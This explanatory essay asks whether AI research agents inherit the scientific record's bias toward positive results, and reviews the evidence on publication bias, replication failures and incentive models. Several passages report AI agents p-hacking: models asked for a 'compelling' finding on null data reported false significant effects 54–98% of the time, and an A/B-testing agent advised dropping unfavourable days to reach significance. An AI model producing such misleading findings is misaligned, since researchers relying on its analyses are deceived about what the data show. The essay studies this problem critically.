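# Do AI research agents inherit the publication incentives of the science they learn from?

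## What it would mean for a research agent to inherit publication incentives

A research agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a programming environment or a literature search, that carries out some or all of a scientific study. The model has learned from a great deal of published science, which is a skewed sample of the studies that scientists run. Researchers are more likely to write up a study, and journals to publish it, when its result is positive. This is called publication bias. Scientists have a career incentive to favor positive results, because these lead to papers, which help them get jobs and grants. An agent has no career, but it may still have learned the same bias from the published science.

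Suppose an agent has data from a randomised trial in which half of the 2,000 participants were in a job-support programme. The agent compares employment a year later and finds no real difference between the groups. It can report that result, rerun the comparison with other control variables or on women only, or write about a different outcome that the programme seems to have affected. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) built this situation in *Inference After Coding Agents*, using simulated data in which the programme had no effect on anything. The data covered nine outcomes, from weekly hours to psychological distress, at six and twelve months. The researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, left it free to explore, and asked it to discuss the alternatives. Across roughly 100 such datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 reported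 a statistically significant effect 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. These were all false positives, which a single test fixed in advance would have produced about 5% of the time.

The prompt asked for a compelling finding, so an agent that was only following instructions could produce the same numbers. The results therefore don't establish that agents behave like scientists under pressure to publish.

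### Significance, specifications and null results

The 5% comes from the definition of statistical significance. Chance alone will make the treated group do a little better or worse than the untreated one. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the treatment does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that probability is 0.05 or less.

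A specification is a complete set of choices for an analysis: the sample, the variables and the statistical model. Employment at twelve months among all participants, adjusted for site, is one specification, and the same comparison among women only is another. P-hacking means trying specifications until one is significant and reporting that one. With nine outcomes at two dates, the job-support trial has 18 possible specifications, without counting subgroups. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or about 60%. They are not independent (people with jobs also have higher earnings), which lowers the figure, but subgroups and optional controls raise it. In the reports that led with a significant result, the median number of tests the agents reported was between 90 and 378, depending on the model.

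In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a real behavioural dataset on 100 people held any interesting patterns. The agent compared all pairs of variables and led with the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). That would be modest evidence from one planned test, but the smallest of fifty independent p-values from pure noise is, on average, about the same size.

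Every number in such a report can be correct. The problem can also arise without the agent running many tests. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that an agent might look at the data, see a larger gap among teenagers than among adults, and test only the teenagers. The p-value is still misleading, because the agent used the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

A null result does not show the effect a study looked for, but on its own it does not prove the effect absent. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a true rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points to their simulated trial, a test fixed in advance missed it in about a fifth of the datasets. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) distinguishes sound experiments that find nothing, failed methods, and cases where nobody can tell which occurred. So an agent is right to check its code after a null result,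 but checking only after null results is a problem.

### What research agents do, and how they work

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some systems cover every stage. The AI Scientist, presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), produces ideas, code, experiments and a manuscript, then reviews its own work. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a more recent system in which a controller runs several coding agents in parallel and checks each stage against a rubric. People working with a development version had a paper accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference. In biomedicine,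 laboratories have confirmed several findings from such systems, though *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

In much everyday use, a researcher gives a coding agent a dataset and a question, and the agent writes and runs the analysis. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 20% had adopted coding agents. Gunsilius and colleagues report a share of 39% among economists.

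These systems share a simple loop. A language model generates text. When the text names a tool and an input for it, a surrounding program runs the command, adds the output to the text the model is working from (its context), and calls the model again. The model's parameters do not change during use, and it keeps no memory between runs unless the program saves notes for it. Any slant an agent brings to a dataset must therefore come from its training or from its context, meaning the instructions, the data and any papers it has retrieved. An agent that searches the literature halfway through a study can take in a biased sample of results regardless of how it was trained.

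Larger systems add model calls that plan or criticise the work, but these critics offer less protection than they seem to. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* that critique improves a text without verifying it, because a reviewing model can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but only the data, the code or a new experiment can settle whether the analysis was valid. Outsiders often cannot check the analysis either. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without a trace, a reader has little chance of finding out how many specifications the agent tried before the one in the paper.

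### What training could pass on

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, including scientific papers. It learns what papers look like and what usually follows a phrase such as "we tested whether". Developers then train it to give answers that win approval. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Another language model, called an LLM judge, can take the place of the people. One known side effect of training on approval is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, because approval is easier to win by pleasing. Reinforcement learning can also use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a persuasive write-up by itself doesn't improve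 the score on those checks.

The journal articles a research agent learns from contain results, not incentives, but incentives helped decide which results were published. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) tries to measure the effect of this selection with a "null result gap", which is the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. Chauhan's estimate for psychology is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. This is rough because the 36% comes from one project of 100 replications, and a replication can miss a true effect. Chauhan argues that an AI system that learns from such a record "inherits a distorted prior" about how often hypotheses survive testing.

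The record may well be distorted in this way. The claim that models inherit the distortion needs separate evidence, because their training text also contains failed replications, statistics textbooks and two decades of complaints about p-hacking, so a model can learn the criticism along with the practice. In a different task, using data on minimum wages, Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the "most statistically compelling finding", and the model declined to lead with it. It wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data "would overstate the evidence". It is unknown whether the model learned this caution in pretraining or in later training.

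A model could learn three things from the scientific record, or from people who favor the same kinds of results: an expectation that studies usually succeed, a habit of working in ways copied from papers, and a preference for positive results even when it has evidence against them. A rival explanation, which involves no inheritance, is that the model is following the user's request or whatever rule gives credit for the task. Any of the four can produce the same false finding in the job-support trial, so we can't tell from the finding alone which one caused it.

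### Telling the four causes apart

The direct test of a learned expectation is to ask the model for probabilities. Lee proposes taking 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, giving a model only what was known at the start of each, and comparing its forecasts with the outcomes. Lee predicts that models will overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed, but has not run the experiment. High forecasts for failed trials would not be enough evidence, since any imperfect forecaster gives some failures good odds. Stronger evidence would be forecasts that are consistently too high, for example if only 40% of the trials given a 60% chance succeeded. The trials should also have ended after the model's training data did, since otherwise that data may include the results. Well-calibrated forecasts would count against a learned expectation, as would errors unrelated to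 differences in publication bias across fields. Lee suggests checking whether models overestimate most in the medical subfields with the most one-sided literature. An agent whose only fault is its expectation should also improve once it is given the true success rate.

The hypotheses a model proposes are weaker evidence of what it expects than the odds it gives when asked. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found that models propose substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, far less often than human authors do. They suggest that one possible reason is that null results are missing from the training data. Approval training is another possible reason, but a less likely one, because models without the later training did not consistently propose more nulls than models with it. Even so, a model could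 rarely propose nulls out of habit, because papers rarely do, and still give sensible odds when asked.

If an agent has copied the conventions of journal articles as a habit, its behaviour should depend on the format of the task. It will lead with a significant estimate and leave the failed specifications to an appendix when it writes a paper, but do so much less when it fills in a laboratory log or a table of all estimates. The habit should also appear where it benefits nobody. A company checking for side effects would welcome a null result, so an agent that still hunts for significance there is probably following a routine. Papers that agents write without supervision are a natural place to look for such habits. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* presents an analysis of 651 policy evaluations that agents wrote with no human guidance, done partly to learn what rhetoric the agents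 had adopted. Behaviour that stays the same across formats, or that changes with who benefits from the result, would be evidence against a habit.

A learned preference is the most serious of the three and the hardest to establish. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to follow the evidence, and a preference for positive results is a failure of integrity. To detect it, an experimenter could give a model pairs of studies, one with a positive result and one with a null, matched for size, quality and the practical importance of their questions. The model would first estimate the odds that each result would hold up, then choose which study to write up, under instructions that favour neither. If its odds are correct and it still keeps choosing the positive study, neither a mistaken expectation nor the instructions can explain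 the choice. Practical importance has to be matched because finding a treatment that works is often more useful than learning that one does not, so choosing the positive study may be reasonable. If the model chooses both kinds of study about equally often once the instructions are neutral, or once it has the correct odds, that would count against a preference.

Obedience does occur, and it is the easiest to test because the experimenter only has to change the request. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. Some staff who wanted a positive result asked, for instance, whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period. In a number of sessions the agent complied and recommended steps such as removing the readings from unfavourable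 days. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), prompts that nudged agents towards the published estimate lowered accuracy on non-reproducible tasks to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for OpenAI's Codex.

But agents do not always follow instructions to favor a particular result, and they may follow them only in part. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to select, from among the defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. For one agent, the instruction changed the written conclusion but barely changed the estimates behind it. A rule that gives credit for certain findings can act like such an instruction. If the prompt awards points for significant findings, an agent may pursue them, and an obedient agent will switch if a new prompt awards the points for accurate null results. Bias that persists after the switch, or that appears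 without any such prompt, needs an explanation other than obedience.

An agent might favour positive results, even when the user has expressed no wish for them, because its training taught it that people like them. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers use "sycophancy" loosely for such behaviour, from agreeing with false claims to withholding corrections. A neutral prompt does not reveal whether an agent is seeking approval or prefers positive results regardless, since the agent may still be guessing at what would please the user. Telling it that the user hopes for a null result should help. An agent that seeks approval would then lean towards the null, while one that prefers positive results would keep finding them.

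In the job-support trial, the simplest explanation for the agents' false findings is that they were obeying the request for a compelling finding. But all four agents received the same request, and their rates of false findings ranged from 54% to 98%. Some difference between the models must explain that range, and it could be a stronger preference for positive results or just a greater readiness to comply.

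## How published science comes to over-report positive results

Research agents can have learned a bias towards positive results from published science only if positive results make up a larger share of what journals print than of what scientists find. T. D. Sterling raised that possibility in 1959, in a paper on how publication decisions might affect the conclusions people draw from significance tests. Twenty years later, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the file drawer problem. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which none of the effects scientists look for are real. About 5% of studies will still reach significance by chance. If journals print only those, every published result will be a false positive, and the other 95% of studies will stay in researchers' file drawers.

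It is difficult to measure how close real fields come to this, because unpublished studies are hard to count. Researchers have tried three approaches: comparing the share of positive results in journals with the share expected statistically, following a known set of studies to see which are published, and repeating published studies.

### Positive results in journals

Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled papers at random from journals in 20 disciplines and kept those whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis. Of these 2,434 papers, 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis.

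That figure does not prove selection. Scientists choose hypotheses they have some reason to believe, and a field that tested safe ideas on large samples could honestly report a very high success rate. Detecting selection requires comparing the figure with how many positive results the studies should have produced.

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It Must Be Very Hard to Publish Null Results*, estimated how often political science abstracts report null results. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to extract information from 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010. On a validation sample, the model missed fewer features than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one non-null result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

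The expected number of null results depends on three quantities. The first is π, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The second is φ, the power of the test, meaning its chance of reaching significance when the effect is real. The third is α, the 5% false positive rate. The probability that a single test gives a null result is then

ρ = 1 − πφ − (1 − π)α.

Briggs and colleagues assumed that three quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are true, which they consider generous, and took an average power of 25% from earlier research on the field. This gives ρ = 0.80. If a typical study runs five independent tests, then 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about a third of all studies, should find nothing significant. The figure in print is 2%, which would mean that a study with only null results has about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract.

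The estimate changes with the assumptions, but not enough to remove the gap. If power were 50% and only half of the hypotheses were true, about 70% of tests would still give null results. Across the plausible range of assumptions, Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results are between ten and a hundred times more likely than null results to enter the published record. They count only results in abstracts, so a null result that appears only in the body of an article counts as missing. The calculation also doesn't show whether a null result is missing because a journal rejected it, the author abandoned it, or the author reran the analysis until the result became significant.

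### Following studies from the start

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could separate some of these causes because they had a complete list of studies. The studies came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, reviewers assess the proposals in advance, and the programme requires adequate statistical power, so poor quality alone cannot explain why some studies went unpublished. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they found none.

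About 60% of the experiments that supported most or all of their hypotheses were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Most of the loss happened before submission. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null studies, and among the studies they did write up, the type of result was not significantly related to whether a study was published.

Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even when they found it interesting, and nine had moved on to other projects. Two of the researchers whose experiments "didn't work out" later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

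So the authors did most of the filtering, but that doesn't rule out a role for the journals. Many authors were acting on what they believed journals wanted, and the few null papers they did submit may have been unusually strong. Experiments on reviewers are a better test of how journals treat null results. The problem seems to be shrinking in this programme. *The File Drawer Problem in Social Science Survey Experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later projects and found that researchers still wrote up null results less often than positive ones, but that the gap was substantially smaller than in the previous decade.

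Drug trials allow an even closer comparison, because companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use them to support an application. The company must specify its main outcome and analysis in advance and later submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

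Of the 74 trials, the FDA judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 3 were published as non-positive, and 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues considered positive. A doctor reading the journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, whereas the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

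The 11 recast trials involved a choice like the one the agent faced in the job-support trial, where it could write about a different outcome once the trial showed no effect on employment. In each of the 11, the outcome that the company had specified in advance was not significant, and the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the original outcome altogether. A reader, or a model in training, could not detect the switch from the article alone.

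Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits, using a standardised effect: the difference between the average outcomes of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The effect was 0.31 across all the FDA's data and 0.41, about a third larger, in the journal articles. For the trials that reached a journal, the FDA's own data gave an effect of 0.37. This suggests that leaving out the unpublished trials raised the effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and that the way the published trials were reported accounts for the rest. The drugs still beat the placebo on average in the full data, but the journal articles overstated the size and reliability of the benefit.

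### Why significant results exaggerate effects

Selection inflates effects even when every researcher runs one planned test and reports it honestly. If many laboratories each test a treatment with a true standardised effect of 0.2 on 50 treated and 50 untreated people, their estimates will differ from 0.2 by chance. The standard error, or typical size of that difference, is about √(2/50) = 0.2, as large as the effect itself.

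An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a laboratory needs an estimate of at least 0.39, nearly twice the true effect. A laboratory that estimates the effect exactly right gets a null result. van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, give a formula for the chance of significance that depends only on the ratio of the true effect to its standard error. Here the ratio is 1, and the formula gives

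Φ(−1.96 − 1) + 1 − Φ(1.96 − 1) ≈ 0.0015 + 0.1685 = 0.17,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The power is therefore about 17%. The first term is the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.

If journals print only the significant positive estimates, readers see the top sixth of the distribution. The average in that group is

0.2 × (1 + φ(0.96) / [1 − Φ(0.96)]) ≈ 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5,

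where φ is now the height of the normal curve. The published effect is two and a half times the true one. Averaging more of the published studies doesn't help, because all of them had to pass the same threshold.

Larger samples reduce the inflation. With about 390 people in each group, the power is 80% and the significant estimates average roughly 0.225, only an eighth above the true effect. Inflation is therefore worst in fields that study small effects with small samples, and p-hacking would add to it.

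### What happens when researchers repeat published studies

If published effects are inflated, new studies of the same questions should find smaller ones. *Investigating the Replicability of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, part of the SCORE project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Research teams repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, and reviewers checked each plan beforehand. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not analysed.

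Replication succeeded for 49% of the papers by the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40% had a null result when replicated, and about 10% had a significant result with the opposite pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

Smaller projects had found much the same. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated studies in psychology, and 35% of the 97 replications included in van Zwet and colleagues' database were significant. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Tyner and colleagues summarise these and other projects in the social and behavioural sciences, reporting that about half of well-powered replications succeeded and that effects were about half as large as in the originals. They describe results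 from a preclinical cancer biology project as similar, so the problem isn't limited to research on human behaviour.

Some shrinkage would occur even without publication bias, because the SCORE teams chose only positive results to repeat, and a result that is positive partly through luck tends to look weaker the second time. But in a subsample of 200 papers, nearly 90% of reported outcomes were significant, so the teams had few null results to pass over, and most of the selection had happened before the teams made their choice.

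A replication can fail even when the original effect is real. In the example above, an exact repeat with the same sample size would miss the effect about five times out of six. Tyner and colleagues tried to avoid this by using large samples, which gave a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the one originally reported. But if the original estimate was two and a half times too large, a study of that size has only about a 45% chance of detecting the true effect. A replication rate near one half is therefore compatible with many of the original effects being real but much smaller than reported.

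The second study may also differ from the first in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred. Replication teams can also make mistakes. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, since both studies may use the same faulty measure.

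The replication rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalyzed the SCORE data in *Evaluation of Replication Success* and found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's.

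Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 16 collections of results, about 180,000 studies in total, and adjusted for missing non-significant results. They estimate that when a result only just reaches significance, an exact replication has a 30% to 44% chance of also being significant in the same direction, but the original has an 85% to 97% chance of having the right direction. By these estimates, a field can have a low replication rate even though most of its significant findings are in the right direction.

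Chauhan's "null result gap" in psychology is based on a 36% replication rate. If van Zwet and colleagues are right, many more than 36% of those findings have the correct direction, so a model that learned them would be less wrong than the gap suggests. It would still overestimate effect sizes and how often studies succeed.

Their optimism applies only when researchers did not p-hack the result or otherwise mishandle the study. The SCORE replications give some reason for caution, because a tenth of them had significant results in the opposite pattern. That is more than I would expect if nearly all the original directions were right.

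 Differences in population or setting could explain some of these reversals.

### Differences between fields

In Fanelli's study, the share of positive results ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. After adjusting for papers that tested several hypotheses, Fanelli found that the odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, than in space science. Fanelli's explanation is that researchers in "softer" fields have more freedom to choose what they test and how they analyse it, and so more room to confirm what they already believe. This pattern did not hold in applied disciplines, where positive results were about equally common in the physical, biological and social sciences. Fields may also differ in how risky their hypotheses are, which these percentages don't measure.

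Van Zwet and colleagues estimated selection more directly, as the probability that a non-significant result appears divided by the probability that a significant one does. A value of 1 would mean no selection. They obtained 0.56 for clinical trial registries, 0.35 for cognitive neuroscience, 0.24 for economics papers and 0.12 for the claims sampled by SCORE. They warn that a single number is too crude to rank fields reliably, but the relatively high value for registries makes sense because a registry can hold results that no journal published.

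Replication rates varied less between disciplines, as the SCORE results show:

| Discipline | Papers tested | Replicated | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
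| Sociology | 18 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Most rows have so few papers that the differences in replication rates could easily be chance. Education has the highest rate, but it is based on only 13 papers.

Practices within a field may matter more than the field itself. In political science, Briggs and colleagues found almost the same pattern in every subfield and in top and lesser journals. Preregistered studies, whose authors record their plans in advance, differed most, with 39% having at least one null result in the abstract, compared with 18% overall. This may be because preregistration restrains authors, or because authors willing to report null results are more likely to preregister. In one comparison in psychology, 96% of standard articles had positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known.

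The file drawer seems fairly small in some areas. *Characterizing the File Drawer* examines trials of programmes that help parents support their children's education, using registries and funders' records to find studies that nobody had written up. Researchers wrote up insignificant results at high rates for test scores, the outcome with the best data.

Researchers disagree about whether the bias has grown over time. Fanelli's *Negative Results Are Disappearing from Most Disciplines and Countries* (2012) bases the conclusion in its title on more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. *A Surge of P-Values Between 0.041 and 0.049 in Recent Decades* reports that negative results were also increasing rapidly. In political science, the share of abstracts with only null results hardly changed between 2010 and 2024.

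### Criticism and correction in the same literature

The studies described so far are part of the critical literature that models learn from. Teaching materials also cover the problem. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) presents the study by Franco and colleagues to students and asks which of the proposed remedies would work best. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* describes how demands for novelty and clean results can lead authors to omit some findings and oversell others. In *Ending Publication Bias*, Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) propose ways to make null and negative results more visible.

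Other researchers publish detailed checks of individual papers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that reran the analyses in 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final datasets but only 28% from the raw data, because they often could not reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and chosen whom to exclude. Reports like these contain the steps that ordinary papers leave out, and an agent could learn from them to document its own steps.

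This material could train a model to discount published effects in general, but it is less useful for deciding which particular findings to doubt. Turner and colleagues could correct the record on 12 antidepressants because the FDA had the results of the unpublished trials. Most topics have no similar archive, and a model's training data will include only the positive papers.

Criticism of p-hacking also gives a model few examples of what to write instead. A good report of a null result would specify which effects the data rule out, for instance that a job-support programme is unlikely to have raised employment by more than two percentage points. In Briggs and colleagues' sample, only about 170 of nearly 40,000 statistical articles (0.42%) made a claim of this kind in the abstract.

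## Theories of how rewarding publication spreads bad methods

Psychologists have known since at least 1962, when Cohen published a widely cited warning, that many of their studies are too small. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, gathered 44 reviews of statistical power covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over the period.

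One theory is that small studies help researchers' careers because they are cheap, so a researcher can run several and publish whichever one gives a significant result. If universities hire people with long publication lists, researchers who work this way will get more of the jobs and train more of the next generation, even if none of them is trying to cheat. A research agent could learn the same methods if its training rewards reports that look like successful papers.

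### How many positive findings are true

To see what low power does to a literature, we need to know how many significant findings are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for this share, called the positive predictive value or PPV. It depends on the power of the tests (1 − β), the false positive rate α, and R, the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one:

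PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R = 0.1. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the true ones. They also get significant results for 5% of the 1,000 false ones, which is 50. The PPV is 80/130, or 62%. With only 20% power, the PPV falls to 20/70, or 29%.

Ioannidis then adds bias, u, the share of results that should have been null but that researchers report as positive. With 80% power and u = 0.3, researchers report 6 more true findings and 285 more false ones, and the PPV drops to 20%. He uses these values for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology. With u = 0.1, a good randomised trial of a treatment that has an even chance of working has a PPV of 85%.

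Another version of the formula covers n independent studies of the same hypothesis, where one significant result is enough for a claim:

PPV = R(1 − β<sup>n</sup>) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> − Rβ<sup>n</sup>).

With 20 studies of each hypothesis and no other bias, the researchers would find nearly all of the 100 true effects, along with about 640 false ones, for a PPV of 13%. Ioannidis was thinking of competing teams, but the same arithmetic applies to one agent that runs 20 independent tests and reports the best result.

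The claim in Ioannidis's title depends on R and u, which are hard to measure. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the argument partly circular, because its assumptions ensure that no study can provide more than modest evidence for an effect. Ioannidis (2007) replied that, even without bias, the PPV is probably below one half for most research outside large studies and randomised trials.

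Another objection is that the formula treats every hypothesis as true or false, whereas real effects vary in size. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated literatures with effects of any size and counted only those above a minimum as true. The PPV was 17% to 20% for the exploratory epidemiology study, depending on the distribution of effects, and 76% to 85% for the randomised trial. Ioannidis's result therefore doesn't depend much on the true-or-false simplification, but it still depends on the assumed bias and how many hypotheses are true.

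Replication helps a great deal in separating true findings from false ones, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the example with 80% power and no bias, a second independent study would confirm 64 of the 80 true findings but only two or three of the 50 false ones. About 96% of the findings that passed both tests would be true.

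### Selection among laboratories

Ioannidis's formula takes researchers' methods as given. Smaldino and McElreath wanted to explain why methods change, so they simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish, all staffed by honest scientists.

Each laboratory has two main traits. Its power, W, is the chance that it recognises a true hypothesis as true. This covers the whole process of investigation, including the choice of analysis, so it is broader than statistical power. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for everything a laboratory does to avoid false positives. Effort takes time, and the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given time step is

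h = 1 − 0.2 log<sub>10</sub>(e).

A laboratory could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but then all the false ones would pass too. Smaldino and McElreath express this trade-off by making the false positive rate depend on both traits:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

The laboratories start with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which gives α = 0.8/16 = 0.05, the conventional false-positive rate. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A positive result is always published and earns 1 point, while a null result on a new hypothesis is never published and earns nothing.

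The two formulas show how much a laboratory gains by cutting effort when its power stays at 0.8:

| Effort | Studies per time step | False positive rate | Studies with a positive result | Papers per time step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 12.5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 26% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory with the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one that starts at an effort of 75. Most of the increase comes from extra false positives, and only a little from working faster.

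After each time step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most points becomes the parent of a new laboratory. The new laboratory copies its parent's traits, except that each trait occasionally changes by a small random amount. The copying represents successful scientists training students who go on to run their own groups, or other groups imitating those scientists.

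Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for each setting, with a million time steps per run. When they held effort fixed and let power change, power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so every study gave a positive result. They considered this unrealistic because institutions can check some aspects of power. When they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell sharply and false discoveries multiplied.

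### Why replication does not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat published studies, and the laboratories' effort still collapsed, even though the terms strongly favoured careful work. Journals accepted every replication, whatever its result, and each one earned the laboratory that ran it half a point. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points, as much as it would earn from 100 new findings.

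This part of the original program contained an error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the original code ignored each laboratory's own replication rate. In the corrected version, laboratories switched almost entirely to replication after about 730,000 steps, then returned to new hypotheses. The rewards help explain this. Leaving aside penalties, a replication earns a guaranteed half point, while a study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of earning one point at the starting level of effort and a 68% chance at the lowest. Replication is therefore worth four times as much at first, but less than a new hypothesis when effort is lowest. The false positive rate still ended at about 67%, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction saying that their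 conclusions were unaffected.

Forcing laboratories to replicate did not prevent the collapse either. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher on average than careless ones, but the highest scores went to some careless laboratories that were lucky enough to avoid a failed replication. Each new laboratory copied the top scorer among ten laboratories, so the lucky careless ones were copied most.

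### Objections to the model

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort only reduces a laboratory's false positives, and false positives earn points. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort also improve the choice of hypotheses, for instance through better theory. With minimal effort, 1% of the hypotheses a laboratory tested were true, and more effort could raise this towards 25%. Many populations then settled into careful work with few false positives, because a laboratory that cut its effort a little would choose worse hypotheses but still test them fairly carefully, and so would get fewer positive results.

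Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses did not have this effect. Effort collapsed, because laboratories no longer needed it to find them. Careful work also required methods capable of a low false positive rate. The careless outcome remained stable in every case, so a field that reached it would tend to stay there. Replication helped only when combined with theory.

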